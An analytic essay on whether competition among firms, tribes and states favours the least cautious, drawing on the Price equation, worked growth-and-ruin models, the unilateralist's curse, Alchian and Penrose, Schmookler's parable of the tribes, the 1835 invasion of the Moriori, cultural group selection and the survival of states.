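# Does competition between societies and firms select for the least cautious?

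## What it means for competition to select against caution

According to an old argument in economics and political thought, competition favours the reckless. Some tribes, states, firms or laboratories hold back by testing a product for longer, keeping money in reserve, or declining to arm. This puts them at a short-term disadvantage. Less cautious rivals grow faster, take the customers or the territory, and in time make up most of the field, even if everyone would prefer a more careful world. Andrew Schmookler made this argument about tribes within reach of a conqueror, and Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, makes a version of it about great powers. It has also become a common worry about companies racing to build artificial intelligence.

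Caution here means giving up speed, output or power now to lower the chance of later harm to oneself or others. A private loss is harm that falls on the reckless actor, as when its factory burns down. An external loss falls on someone else, such as a neighbour, a customer or a cautious rival.

People who say that competition selects against caution may be making either of two claims. The weak selection claim is that competition favours less cautious actors under some conditions. The inevitability claim is that competition always ends by favouring the least cautious actors, unless someone abolishes competition. One good case establishes the weak claim, and one lasting counterexample refutes the inevitability claim. If only the weak claim is true, it makes sense to find the conditions that favour recklessness and change them. If the inevitability claim is true, changing the conditions at best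 delays the outcome, and the only remedy is a power strong enough to end the competition.

### Selection, adaptation and the Price equation

Selection makes a trait more common because the actors that have it survive, grow or are copied more than others. In adaptation, actors stay in the field and change their own conduct, by choice, by imitation or under pressure. A haulage company that lets its drivers rest when its rivals do not might go bankrupt as a result, which is selection, or it might stay in business and stop letting them rest, which is adaptation. The roads become equally dangerous either way, but a policy that would prevent the bankruptcy might not stop the company from ending its drivers' rest.

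Selection can act on caution only if actors differ in how cautious they are, those differences last, and growth or survival depends on them. The differences may not last, because firms change managers and governments change hands. A firm that is careful one year and careless the next has no stable level of caution.

George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London, thought that this logic applied well beyond biology. In an essay that he wrote around 1970 and that appeared only after his death, Price (1995) counted the rise and fall of firms and products as cases of selection, and complained that nobody had produced a general theory of it. His own contribution was an equation, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives in a few lines. Give each actor a share q of the total size of the field, a caution score z, and a growth factor w (1.04 for an actor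 that grows 4%). Write Z for the average caution in the field, weighted by size, and W for the average growth factor. Then over one period

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here Δ means "change in", E is the size-weighted average over all actors, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more cautious actors grow faster and negative when they grow more slowly. If a prime marks values at the end of the period, the change in average caution is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z splits this into Σ(q′ − q)z, the effect of changing shares, and Σq′(z′ − z), the effect of changing conduct. Since an actor's new share q′ equals qw/W, the effect of changing shares is the covariance divided by W.

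Average caution changes partly because cautious and reckless actors grow at different rates, which is selection and is measured by the covariance term. It also changes because actors alter their behaviour along the way. This adaptation falls under the remaining term, though Frank stresses that the term also includes everything else that selection leaves out, such as accidents. Applying this to firms requires one judgement call, about how to classify imitation. If we follow each firm through time, an established company that copies a reckless rival belongs under adaptation, while a new company that models itself on the rival counts as the rival's offspring and belongs under selection.

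Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield saying so, and cites Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you must always score one goal more than your opponent. Frank accepts the word, which he says he used first, but replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting one thing as another that is easier to work with. Whether or not it is a tautology, the equation cannot settle whether competition selects against caution, because it leaves the sign of the covariance open. Settling that requires evidence on whether careful actors in a given field grow more slowly.

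Frank also shows how to apply the equation to groups and then again within each group. Biologists call this multilevel selection, and the two levels can favor opposite traits. A country's average caution may fall because its careless firms outgrow its careful ones, even while careful countries outgrow careless ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry has a hundred firms of equal size. Fifty are cautious and grow 4% a year. The other fifty are reckless and grow 8%, but each has a probability p every year of a disaster that destroys it. Firms never change type and nobody founds new ones, so only selection can change the reckless firms' share of the industry.

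On average, a reckless firm's size grows by a factor of 1.08 × (1 − p) each year, against 1.04 for a cautious firm. The two are equal when

p = 1 − 1.04/1.08 ≈ 3.7%

Below this break-even chance of ruin, selection favours the reckless, and above it the cautious. After twenty years a cautious firm has grown to 2.19 times its original size, and a reckless firm that is still standing to 4.66 times. At p = 2%, two thirds of the reckless firms are still standing, so the reckless side has grown by an expected factor of 3.11 and holds 59% of the industry. At p = 6% only 29% of them are left, the expected factor is 1.35, and the reckless hold 38%. (These shares are ratios of expected sizes. Any single run of the industry would scatter around them.)

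So the weak claim holds in this industry at one value of p and fails at another, which shows that the inevitability claim is not a logical truth. The break-even point also depends heavily on how much faster reckless firms grow. If they grew at 5% instead of 8%, a yearly chance of ruin of just under 1% would cancel their advantage.

Suppose instead that the disaster, again with a yearly chance p, destroys all hundred firms, including the cautious ones. There are then firms left to compare only in histories where it never strikes. After twenty years in those histories, every reckless firm has grown by a factor of 4.66 and every cautious firm by a factor of 2.19, so the reckless hold 68%, whatever p is. At p = 50%, the industry would have about one chance in a million of lasting twenty years, but if it did, the reckless would still hold 68%.

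| Yearly chance of disaster | Reckless firms left after 20 years, if each ruins only itself | Their share of total size | Chance that any firm is left, if the disaster destroys everyone | Reckless share if the industry survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 68% | 100% | 68% |
| 2% | 33 | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| 3.7% | 24 | 50% | 47% | 68% |
| 6% | 15 | 38% | 29% | 68% |

A disaster that removes cautious and reckless firms in the same proportion leaves their relative numbers unchanged, however large it is. Competition therefore selects against recklessness only to the extent that the loss falls on the reckless firms themselves.

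Most real disasters lie between these extremes. Suppose a disaster wipes out only a fraction s of the reckless firm's size, because limited liability, an insurer or a public rescue shifts the rest of the loss to outsiders. The break-even yearly chance of disaster is then 3.7% divided by s. Selection turns against a firm that bears half of the damage only when its yearly chance of disaster exceeds 7.4%, and against a firm that bears a quarter only when it exceeds 14.8%.

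Selection also takes time. When p = 6%, it runs against the reckless, but after five years about 73% of the reckless firms are still in business, and each is 21% larger than a cautious firm. Anyone who looks only at the surviving firms will conclude that recklessness is the better strategy. If the cautious firms draw this conclusion and become reckless, adaptation can spread recklessness while selection is removing it.

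Adaptation can also reduce caution much faster than selection does. If a cautious firm scores 1, a reckless firm scores 0, and average caution starts at 0.5, selection at p = 2% lowers the average by about 0.004 in the first year. If one in ten of the cautious firms also turned reckless during that year, the average would fall by a further 0.05, more than eleven times as much.

Over very long periods, the expected share averages over very different outcomes. After two hundred years at p = 2%, the same calculation gives the reckless 97% of the industry, but on average fewer than one of the fifty reckless firms survives. In about 41% of histories none does, and the cautious firms own everything. In the rest at least one survives, and a single survivor is nearly forty times the size of all fifty cautious firms together. Competition therefore favours the reckless here if one is asking about average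 size, but not if one is asking about the fate of a typical reckless firm.

### Reckless action without selection

A group of actors can also reach a reckless result without selection. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this can happen even when no actor grows or fails and none is selfish. Several actors can each take a step that affects all of them, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or releasing sulphate particles to cool the planet. Each wants to take the step only if it would do good overall, and each estimates its effects independently, with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it will still be taken if even one of them wrongly judges it to be beneficial.

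If each of N actors has a chance e of mistaking the harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − e)^N. With five actors and a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and overpay. The group's average estimate may be sound, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone takes the step, and the more estimates there are, the further the highest tends to lie above the true value. In their main example, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the step is −1. A single actor then wrongly takes the step about 16% of the time, and at least one member of a group of four does so about half the time. Actors who understood this would require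 a higher estimate before proceeding. In one version of the model, each of two actors should proceed only when its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1.

From outside, this looks a lot like selection against caution, since the least cautious member of the group sets the outcome in both. The cures differ, though. Taking away the profits of recklessness does nothing about the curse, because nobody was acting for profit. Pooling information helps, and so does agreeing to abide by a vote. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists who in 1974 agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. (The authors also mention a complication that lets something like selection back in. An actor that once judged a project to be a bad idea may have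 stopped building the capacity to carry it out, so a vote among those who are still capable will lean towards the enthusiasts.)

The curse can also make a group too cautious. Where any single member can block a step, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides and the group acts too seldom. Having many actors produces recklessness only in combination with a rule, or an absence of rules, that lets one of them act for all.

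It is unclear how much damage the curse has done in practice. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that a general habit of deferring to the group would have improved history, since so much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes of lone actors may be easier to remember than the failures, and that past societies may have pressed people so hard to conform that a bias towards action did some good. They do not count cases to test these explanations.

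### Do markets really select among firms?

Economists brought selection into the theory of the firm without safety in mind. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs, not by the marginal calculations in the textbooks. This started a controversy over why anyone should believe the theory's predictions if managers do not calculate in the way it requires. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, describes how historians have placed Armen Alchian's work at the end of that controversy.

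Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that competition can favour profitable firms even if nobody calculates how to maximise profits. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. Alchian distinguished "adapting" by the individual from "adopting" by the environment, which corresponds closely to the difference between adaptation and selection. Stephen Enke made the same point in a passage that Rendall quotes, observing that the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than those dying outside. Milton Friedman used similar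 reasoning to defend the assumption that firms behave as if they maximised profits.

The same process that removes inefficient firms will also remove careful ones if resting drivers or testing products raises their costs and brings them nothing in return. Alchian similarly wrote that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky rather than to logical, careful, fact-gathering individuals".

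But other parts of Alchian's paper limit what one can conclude. Survival depends on how a firm compares with its actual competitors, and Alchian notes that somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A field in which everyone is careful can therefore stay careful until a careless rival appears, since competition can only select among things that somebody tries. A law that keeps anyone from trying the reckless option can keep the standard for survival where it is.

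Luck also makes historical cases harder to interpret. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, around a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that its policies helped it survive, unless one knows how many firms started out with it. Alchian also observes that people who break with convention and succeed "become" innovators, while those who fail "become" reckless violators of tried-and-true rules. If historians call a firm reckless only after it has collapsed, they will find that recklessness always fails, so a fair test has to measure caution before the outcome is known.

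Edith Penrose published the best-known objection to Alchian in 1952. Animals bear more young than can survive, so some must die and the rest are always under pressure. Penrose pointed out that nothing comparable ensures an excess of new firms, and that real competition does not seem fierce enough that only the best adapted survive. If she is right, most markets have some slack, and a careful firm with somewhat higher costs may survive for a long time.

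The objection is a good one, but I think it counts against only one part of the argument about caution, the prediction that careful firms will vanish.

Penrose's point about births does much less to weaken the prediction that cautious firms will shrink in importance. In the worked example, nobody founds a firm and no cautious firm dies, yet reckless firms still come to hold most of the industry if the risk is low enough. Rendall points out more generally that in economics, unlike in biology, the weight of a trait depends on the size of its carriers as well as their number. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, build on Price's definition to distinguish subset selection, in which a population only loses members, from generative selection, in which the survivors also give rise to new ones. Penrose's point applies mainly to generative selection.

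There is also evidence that markets do not always remove the firms that theory predicts they will. Klein (2007), in *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, describes a study by Nishimura and colleagues of Japanese firms in the 1990s. During the banking crisis of 1996–97, relatively efficient firms closed while relatively inefficient ones survived. Nishimura and colleagues concluded that natural selection had broken down. Another reading in the same post is that selection worked as usual but abnormal bank lending had changed what it favoured, so the most and least efficient firms both did well while those in the middle suffered. On either reading, survival depended on the behaviour of banks as well as on how well firms were run.

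Penrose's second complaint bears directly on the inevitability claim. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, shows that she objected to leaving out human motives, and to the aura of "naturalness" and "even inevitability" that biological language gives to the growth of firms. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that blooms only because the gardener sacrifices the buds around it, and called this a law of nature and of God. Although Penrose softened towards evolutionary economics later in life, her warning still applies to arguments about caution, because legislators, courts, insurers and lenders set a good part of the growth rates and the division of losses in the worked example.

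## Peaceful societies within reach of conquerors

Legislators and courts can change what competition rewards among firms, but for most of history independent societies had no higher authority that could do the same. The American writer Andrew Schmookler thought competition had done the most harm among such societies. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), he wanted a theory of history that was Darwinian in the strict sense, with a variety of societies and a consistent process that selects among them. He rejected the common-sense view that people try out ways of living and keep the ones that suit them. If that were so, he asked, why were the monuments of the ancient world built by the labour of slaves whose ancestors had been free?

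### The parable of the tribes

In Schmookler's account, hunting and gathering bands lived within limits set by nature. Civilisation removed those limits because more complex societies could organise ever more people over ever more land. Human populations tend to grow until early deaths check them, so a society that has expanded to its neighbour's border must either accept those deaths or commit aggression by expanding further. Because no higher authority exists to forbid aggression, some society will eventually choose it.

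Schmookler's parable begins with a group of tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can have it. But if all but one choose peace, and that one is strong and wants to expand, he sees four possible outcomes for a threatened tribe. The aggressor may destroy it and take its land, or subjugate it and remake it to serve the conqueror. The tribe may flee to a remote and undesirable place, leaving its homeland to the growing empire. Or it may defend itself, but to succeed it has to copy whatever made its enemy strong. Schmookler calls these outcomes destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation. He argues that each of them spreads "the ways of power" through the whole system, so a single aggressor is enough to start the process and the other tribes cannot stop it by remaining peaceful.

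Destruction is clearly selection, since the peaceful tribe disappears and the conqueror takes its place. Withdrawal is also selection, even if nobody dies. The refugees keep their customs but now live on poor land, and any average weighted by territory shifts towards the conqueror. Imitation is adaptation, and absorption mixes selection with adaptation. An absorbed tribe no longer exists as an independent society, but its people live on and are forced to change, so how absorption is classified depends on whether one counts societies or people.

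Suppose ten tribes hold equal territories and one turns conqueror. It destroys two of the others, absorbs two and drives two into the hills, and the last three arm themselves. The conqueror now holds seven tenths of the land and the three armed tribes hold the rest. No peaceful tribe is left on the land, but a third of this change happened because three undefeated tribes armed themselves.

Schmookler's argument is about power, which is not the same as recklessness. A tribe that trains a militia but never raids anyone has become stronger without becoming an aggressor. If all the surviving tribes do this, they are better armed than before and may still be at peace. Schmookler accepts something close to this when he writes that the process is "not hostile to human welfare, simply indifferent". A powerful society needs some internal order and enough food to keep its people working, so the struggle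 for power also rules out some bad ways to live.

He also denies that the parable is rigidly deterministic. Wise or foolish leaders can change what happens to a people, and things such as antibiotics and the idea of liberty spread because people want them. But he holds that the overall direction of events was inevitable once civilisation had begun. He concedes that this is hard to prove from history. The main changes in human society have increased competitive power, but many also helped people do other things they wanted, and may have spread for that reason.

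Another difficulty is that the parable is very hard to refute. A tribe that loses confirms it, and so does one that fights and wins, because it has taken up the ways of power. Even a league of peaceful tribes that held off the conqueror would confirm it, because the league would have to organise for war. A counterexample would have to be a society that stayed within reach of an aggressor, kept its land and did not change.

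### The Moriori and the landing of 1835

The Moriori, the first people of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, resemble the peaceful tribe of the parable as closely as any real society does. Their ancestors arrived between about 1000 and 1400, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the New Zealand government office that handles treaty settlements. They developed a society with little difference of rank and outlawed war and killing. According to Moriori tradition, a chief called Nunuku imposed the law after a period of fighting. Two people with a quarrel could still fight with wooden rods, but only until one drew blood.

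The law lasted for 24 generations, according to *The British*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia. For nearly all of that time, no outsider was within reach. The first recorded European ship came in 1791, followed by sealers and whalers, some with Māori crewmen who took news of the islands back to the mainland. Centuries of peace on the Chathams therefore show that a society can keep such a law when it has no armed neighbours, but are not evidence that the law could survive competition.

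In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed on the Chatham Islands from an overcrowded British ship, the *Rodney*. Te Tari Whakatau says they had heard the islands were attractive and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance, so the Moriori law against killing was one reason for the attack. Many of the newcomers were weak from the voyage, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began to walk the land, which was a way of claiming it.

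About a thousand Moriori met at Te Awapātiki to decide what to do. Te Ara describes a council of 1,000 men, which is hard to reconcile with a total population of under 2,000. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) dates the meeting to March 1836. The younger men wanted to fight, and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with the gods that nobody could break. Their view prevailed. When the people went back to their villages, the newcomers attacked, killed many, and enslaved the rest.

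| Date | Moriori population | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before European contact | at least 2,000 | Te Tari Whakatau |
| 1835 | about 1,700 | Solomon (2019), in *Introduction* |
| 1862 | 101 | Te Ara |
| 1870 | just under 100 | Te Tari Whakatau |
| 1901, on the main island only | 31 | Te Tari Whakatau |

Direct killing accounts for a minority of these deaths. Māori accounts put the number killed in 1835–36 at about 300, or one sixth of the population. Records that Moriori elders made give 1,561 deaths in all between 1835 and 1863, so the first killings make up about a fifth of the total. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown broke its 1840 treaty with Māori, reported on the islands in 2001 in *Rekohu*. Verdon, covering the report for the *New Zealand Herald*, cites a list from 1862 of 226 people killed and 1,366 dead of "despair". These add up to 1,592, which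 is 31 more than Te Ara's total. (A swapped digit could explain nearly all of the gap, since 1,336 deaths from despair would give 1,562.)

The elders' category of despair, *kongenge* in Moriori, does not separate grief from hunger, overwork or infection. In a passage reprinted in *Michael King (NZ historian)* (2021), the historian Michael King says that Bishop Selwyn was still reporting a steep decline from despair in 1848. According to Te Ara, many Moriori died of diseases that Europeans had brought. Such diseases may also explain why the population was already below 2,000 when the *Rodney* arrived. Nobody can now say how many of the later deaths would have happened without the invasion. But the slaves had poor housing and did extreme labour, both of which make infections more deadly. Their captors also forbade them to marry or have children, so the population could not replace those it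 lost.

This is strong evidence for the weak selection claim, but from a single case. A people who had given up killing were attacked by one that had not, and within a generation they lost most of their number and nearly all of their land. The loss fell entirely on them, and the aggressors gained from it. It is less clear what would have happened if the young men had won the argument for fighting. Their people outnumbered the attackers, but the attackers came from a New Zealand where tribes with muskets had been fighting one another for decades.

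The later history of the land fits the parable less well. By 1870 most of the conquerors had gone home to Taranaki, on New Zealand's North Island, and the Moriori were again the majority among the Polynesian inhabitants of the Chathams, with just under 100 people to about 20 Māori. That June the Native Land Court, a colonial court, sat for eight days to decide who owned the islands. It gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840 if the conquerors had then occupied the land, and it awarded 97.3% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga. Moriori custom did not recognise conquest as a source of title. Under a different rule, the absent conquerors might have kept much less. Britain had annexed the islands to New Zealand in 1842, and the *Crown Apology* (2020) admits that officials already knew then that Moriori were enslaved. Officials did nothing to help until the late 1850s, and a resident magistrate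 did not proclaim the slaves free until 1863. The Crown therefore had authority over both peoples for most of this period, but it left the conquest alone for years and then gave it legal force.

Descendants of the two sides still disagree about parts of the story. Wheeler (2016), in *Portrayals of the Moriori People*, calls King's 1989 history the definitive work, but Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri (2021), the Chatham Islands branch of the tribe, objects to the book's influence. It also asked for changes to the historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*. The committee examining the bill declined, calling the account an accurate summary of facts agreed between Moriori and the Crown.

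The Moriori did not die out, although generations of New Zealanders learned at school that they had. The 1916 and 1946 editions of *The School Journal*, a government publication, portrayed them as an inferior race whom Māori had driven out of New Zealand, and many people thought the last Moriori had died with Tommy Solomon in 1933. According to Te Tari Whakatau, 872 adults and 860 children are registered with the Moriori trust, which believes that more have yet to register. Parliament passed their settlement into law in November 2021. Their leaders also reject being described as a conquered people. In a statement published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, before the settlement was signed in February 2020, they say that their ancestors chose to keep the law of peace and never broke it. In the terms of the parable, the Moriori lost their land and most of their people, but the survivors were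 not converted.

### Competition between groups and cooperation within them

To seize an archipelago, nine hundred people must be able to organise a voyage, share out supplies and trust one another in a fight. The main argument against reading history as a triumph of the ruthless starts from this need for cooperation. Darwin wrote that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another and sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014) defend a modern version of this idea in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. They argue that groups differ in their norms and institutions, that people learn these from those around them, and that groups whose norms help them cooperate tend to replace groups without such norms.

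They describe three ways this can happen. First, a group may grow faster, split into daughter groups, or win wars. Second, people in a struggling group may copy a more successful one. Third, people may leave a badly run group for a better one, which gains members without attacking anybody. Such migration matters for Schmookler's argument because it lets a society grow at its neighbours' expense by being a good place to live.

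Competition can select between groups only if they stay different from one another even though people move and marry between them. Richerson and colleagues think that conformity and punishment keep them different. They add that punishment can sustain almost any norm, whether or not it helps the group. Nunuku's law, backed by divine sanction, seems to have been such a norm, stable enough that the council upheld it even when it had become ruinous.

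The best-known attempt to measure the speed of the process is *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They used records from New Guinea, where anthropologists had arrived soon enough after tribal warfare ended to reconstruct which groups had disappeared. Soltis and his colleagues found that between about 2% and 31% of local groups died out per generation, depending on the region. The members of a defeated group often survived and took refuge with relatives elsewhere, but the group and its customs were gone. From these rates, they estimated that a single useful trait would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread by the replacement of groups.

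A simplified calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that a tenth of groups have a useful trait, that only groups without it ever die out, and that copies of randomly chosen surviving groups take their places. If a fraction e of the groups without the trait disappears in each generation, the ratio of groups with the trait to groups without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e). To go from 10% of groups to 90%, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase. The number of generations needed is

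ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

When e is 10%, the process takes about 42 generations, or just over a thousand years at 25 years each. When e is 20%, it takes about 20 generations, or almost 500 years. Real groups also die out for reasons unrelated to the trait, which slows the process further.

Group replacement at New Guinea rates is too slow to explain how a cooperative norm, or ruthlessness, could spread within a century. When customs change that fast, people must be copying each other or responding to a threat. Muskets spread among the Māori tribes within a few decades, largely because tribes without them saw what happened to their neighbours. In Schmookler's terms, this was far more imitation than destruction.

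### What the critics dispute

Many critics of cultural group selection doubt that culture passes from one generation to the next faithfully enough to evolve in a Darwinian way, though critics seldom deny that some groups outlast others. Richerson and colleagues count Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides among the doubters. If children rebuild their culture from their own psychology and circumstances instead of inheriting it, a victorious group has no stable norms to pass on.

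Others think competition between groups isn't needed to explain large-scale cooperation. People help their relatives, repay favours and protect their reputations, and biologists already use these motives to explain cooperation in other animals. Richerson and colleagues agree that all of this happens, but doubt that it explains cooperation among thousands of strangers. Some evolutionary psychologists reply that the human mind evolved in small bands where almost everyone met again, and that people now treat strangers as if they too might meet again. On this view, large-scale cooperation is a side effect of old instincts. A few critics, including the biologist Stuart West and his colleagues, think much of the dispute is confusion over words.

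The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith, though sympathetic to the theory, found too little evidence for it. Richerson and colleagues claim "robust qualitative support" for it but admit that they cannot say precisely how much it matters compared with rival theories.

In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) looked for evidence in modern economies that competition between groups favours cooperative norms. If it does, people whose firms face tougher competition should become more trusting, because firms whose staff cannot work together will do badly. Using survey data, they report that trust was higher among people who worked in firms facing more competition. It also rose among people living in states where competition increased, and among people who moved to more competitive industries. The last comparison helps address the concern that trusting people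 end up in certain lines of work, though people who change industry may differ from those who stay.

They also ran a laboratory experiment with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pool that the whole group shares. Everyone does best if all contribute, but each player is tempted to hold back, and contributions usually fall from round to round. In the competitive version, a group received its share of the pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another randomly chosen group. This made contributing riskier, but players contributed more in every round, contributions did not show the usual decline, and players afterwards reported more trust in people generally.

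This is good evidence that competition between groups can make people cooperate more, but it is weaker evidence for selection. No group in the laboratory died out or founded another, and the players were adapting to incentives that the rules had changed. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a similar experiment in which cooperation rose sharply although the players were shuffled into new groups every round. Its explanation is that competition brings each person's interest into line with the group's. The survey results could come from selection among firms, but managers who encourage teamwork when business gets harder would produce the same pattern.

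Results also depend on who is competing with whom. *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014) reports on an investment game among acquaintances. People were more willing to trust a partner when they competed, whether within their own group or against another group. But competing within their own group also made them less trustworthy, and they returned less of what others had entrusted to them. A firm that ranks its employees against one another may therefore undo the cooperation that competition with other firms would encourage.

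### Cooperation with insiders and caution towards outsiders

Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama cooperated well enough among themselves to cross the sea and take the Moriori's islands, and this cooperation made them more dangerous to their hosts. In Darwin's argument, the victorious tribe is generous to its own members but need not spare anyone else. Competition between groups can favour both people who look after their comrades and groups that harm their neighbours, as long as the neighbours bear the loss.

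*The evolution of power and the divergence of cooperative norms* (Smaldino and Makowsky, 2016) models competition between groups with and without direct conflict. Without it, the groups with the most cooperative members did best, although the least cooperative individuals did best within each group. With raiding and warfare, selection increasingly favoured groups that gave more influence to their richest members. The ordinary members of these groups cooperated, even with outsiders, and so produced the resources for conflict. Their leaders, who did not share these cooperative norms, decided how the group behaved towards other groups. The model shows what could happen under its assumptions, not how often it has happened. But it does show that one cannot infer how cautiously a society will treat its neighbours from how decent its members are.

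The evidence from firms is a little more hopeful on this point, because Francois and colleagues found a rise in generalised trust, meaning trust in people at large and not just co-workers. But people can trust strangers and still harm them. For example, employees of a close-knit company could trust their customers and still dump the company's waste in those customers' river.

Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew asked members of four herding peoples in Kenya about their norms and their willingness to cooperate with one another's groups. The study, which *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (ASU News, 2020) describes as a successful test of cultural group selection, found that people were more willing to cooperate with groups whose norms resembled their own. If that holds more widely, a peaceful society has least protection from neighbours who do not share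 its rules. Moriori and Māori were both Polynesian peoples, but after centuries apart, Moriori regarded killing as forbidden while Māori regarded conquest as a way to acquire land.

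## Great powers and the survival of reckless states

Schmookler thought that without an authority above them, independent societies would all have to adopt the ways of the most aggressive one. Five years earlier, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz had also started from the lack of such an authority but come close to the opposite conclusion. He argued that competition punishes imprudent states, so most of the states that last will be those that look after their own security.

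Waltz belonged to the realist school, which explains international politics by states' pursuit of power and safety. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced war to a human lust for power, and by the 1970s many scholars doubted that one could treat a government as a single rational actor. Rendall argues that Waltz got around this problem as economists had a generation earlier, when they learned that managers did not calculate as the textbooks assumed. Waltz cites neither Alchian nor Friedman in the book, but he makes a similar argument by comparing states to firms, which may "blunder along" while the market selects those that happen to be well run.

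Waltz describes two ways that prudent policies prevail. Competition weeds out the states that fail, which is selection, and other states copy those that succeed, which he calls socialization and is mostly adaptation. He expects the survivors to put expedience before ideology, depend little on other states, and turn down cooperation that would benefit a partner more than themselves. The small island of Melos defied Athens during the Peloponnesian War, and the Athenians destroyed it. The Melians' choice is hard to explain if states are rational, but Waltz expects only that states will suffer for such imprudence.

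Prudence in this sense is narrower than caution. A state that refuses a disarmament treaty because its rival would gain more is prudent by Waltz's standard, even if the refusal endangers third countries. If he is right, competition removes states that endanger themselves but may well spare those that endanger only others.

### How often states die

The strength of this selection depends on how often states die, and on whether the imprudent ones die more often. Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defines a state's death as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, one state died every three years on average, when there were about a third as many states as now. If that means roughly 65 states, each had about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year. Even if all these deaths had been among the more reckless half of states, their yearly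 chance of dying would have been only about 1%. In the worked example with firms, a risk of that size cancelled a growth advantage of one percentage point a year, but was far too small to cancel an advantage of four.

Kinstler (2026), in *How States Die*, gives Fazal's full count as 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000, most of them violent. (Kinstler writes that all 207 existed in 1816, but the world had far fewer states then, so 207 must be the total for the whole period.) About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, including the Netherlands, which Fazal counts as dying in 1940.

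There is also little sign that the states that died were mainly the imprudent ones. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival, and location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival feared that the other would seize the buffer first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland was in this position, and Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asks whether Switzerland and Sweden conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany occupied in 1940.

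Diplomatic standing also affected whether states outside Europe survived. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal says that such a slight often preceded invasion. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths have counted non-Western states. *Before Colonization*, a review of their work in Asian Review of Books, reports that the number fell from 1816–20 onwards and that colonialism was a key cause. Conquest was therefore common in the nineteenth century, but a cautious foreign policy could not have changed a country's location between two rivals or made Britain send it an ambassador.

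After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016) that if the lack of a world government makes life dangerous for states, the danger should be most apparent in the weakest ones. Yet micro-states have multiplied and survived, which suggests that the present system is permissive. This is strong evidence against harsh selection today, but much weaker evidence about the nineteenth century, when a weak state could not count on its neighbours to respect its borders.

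### Surviving at the top

Waltz responded to the low death rate of states by comparing them to large firms in a market with few competitors. Such firms seldom go bankrupt, he said, but their fortunes still rise and fall, and the fittest are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but that it changes the theory. Survival is easy, since states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and outlasted stronger states. Becoming and remaining a great power is hard, and the policies that achieve this may be quite different from those that keep a state alive.

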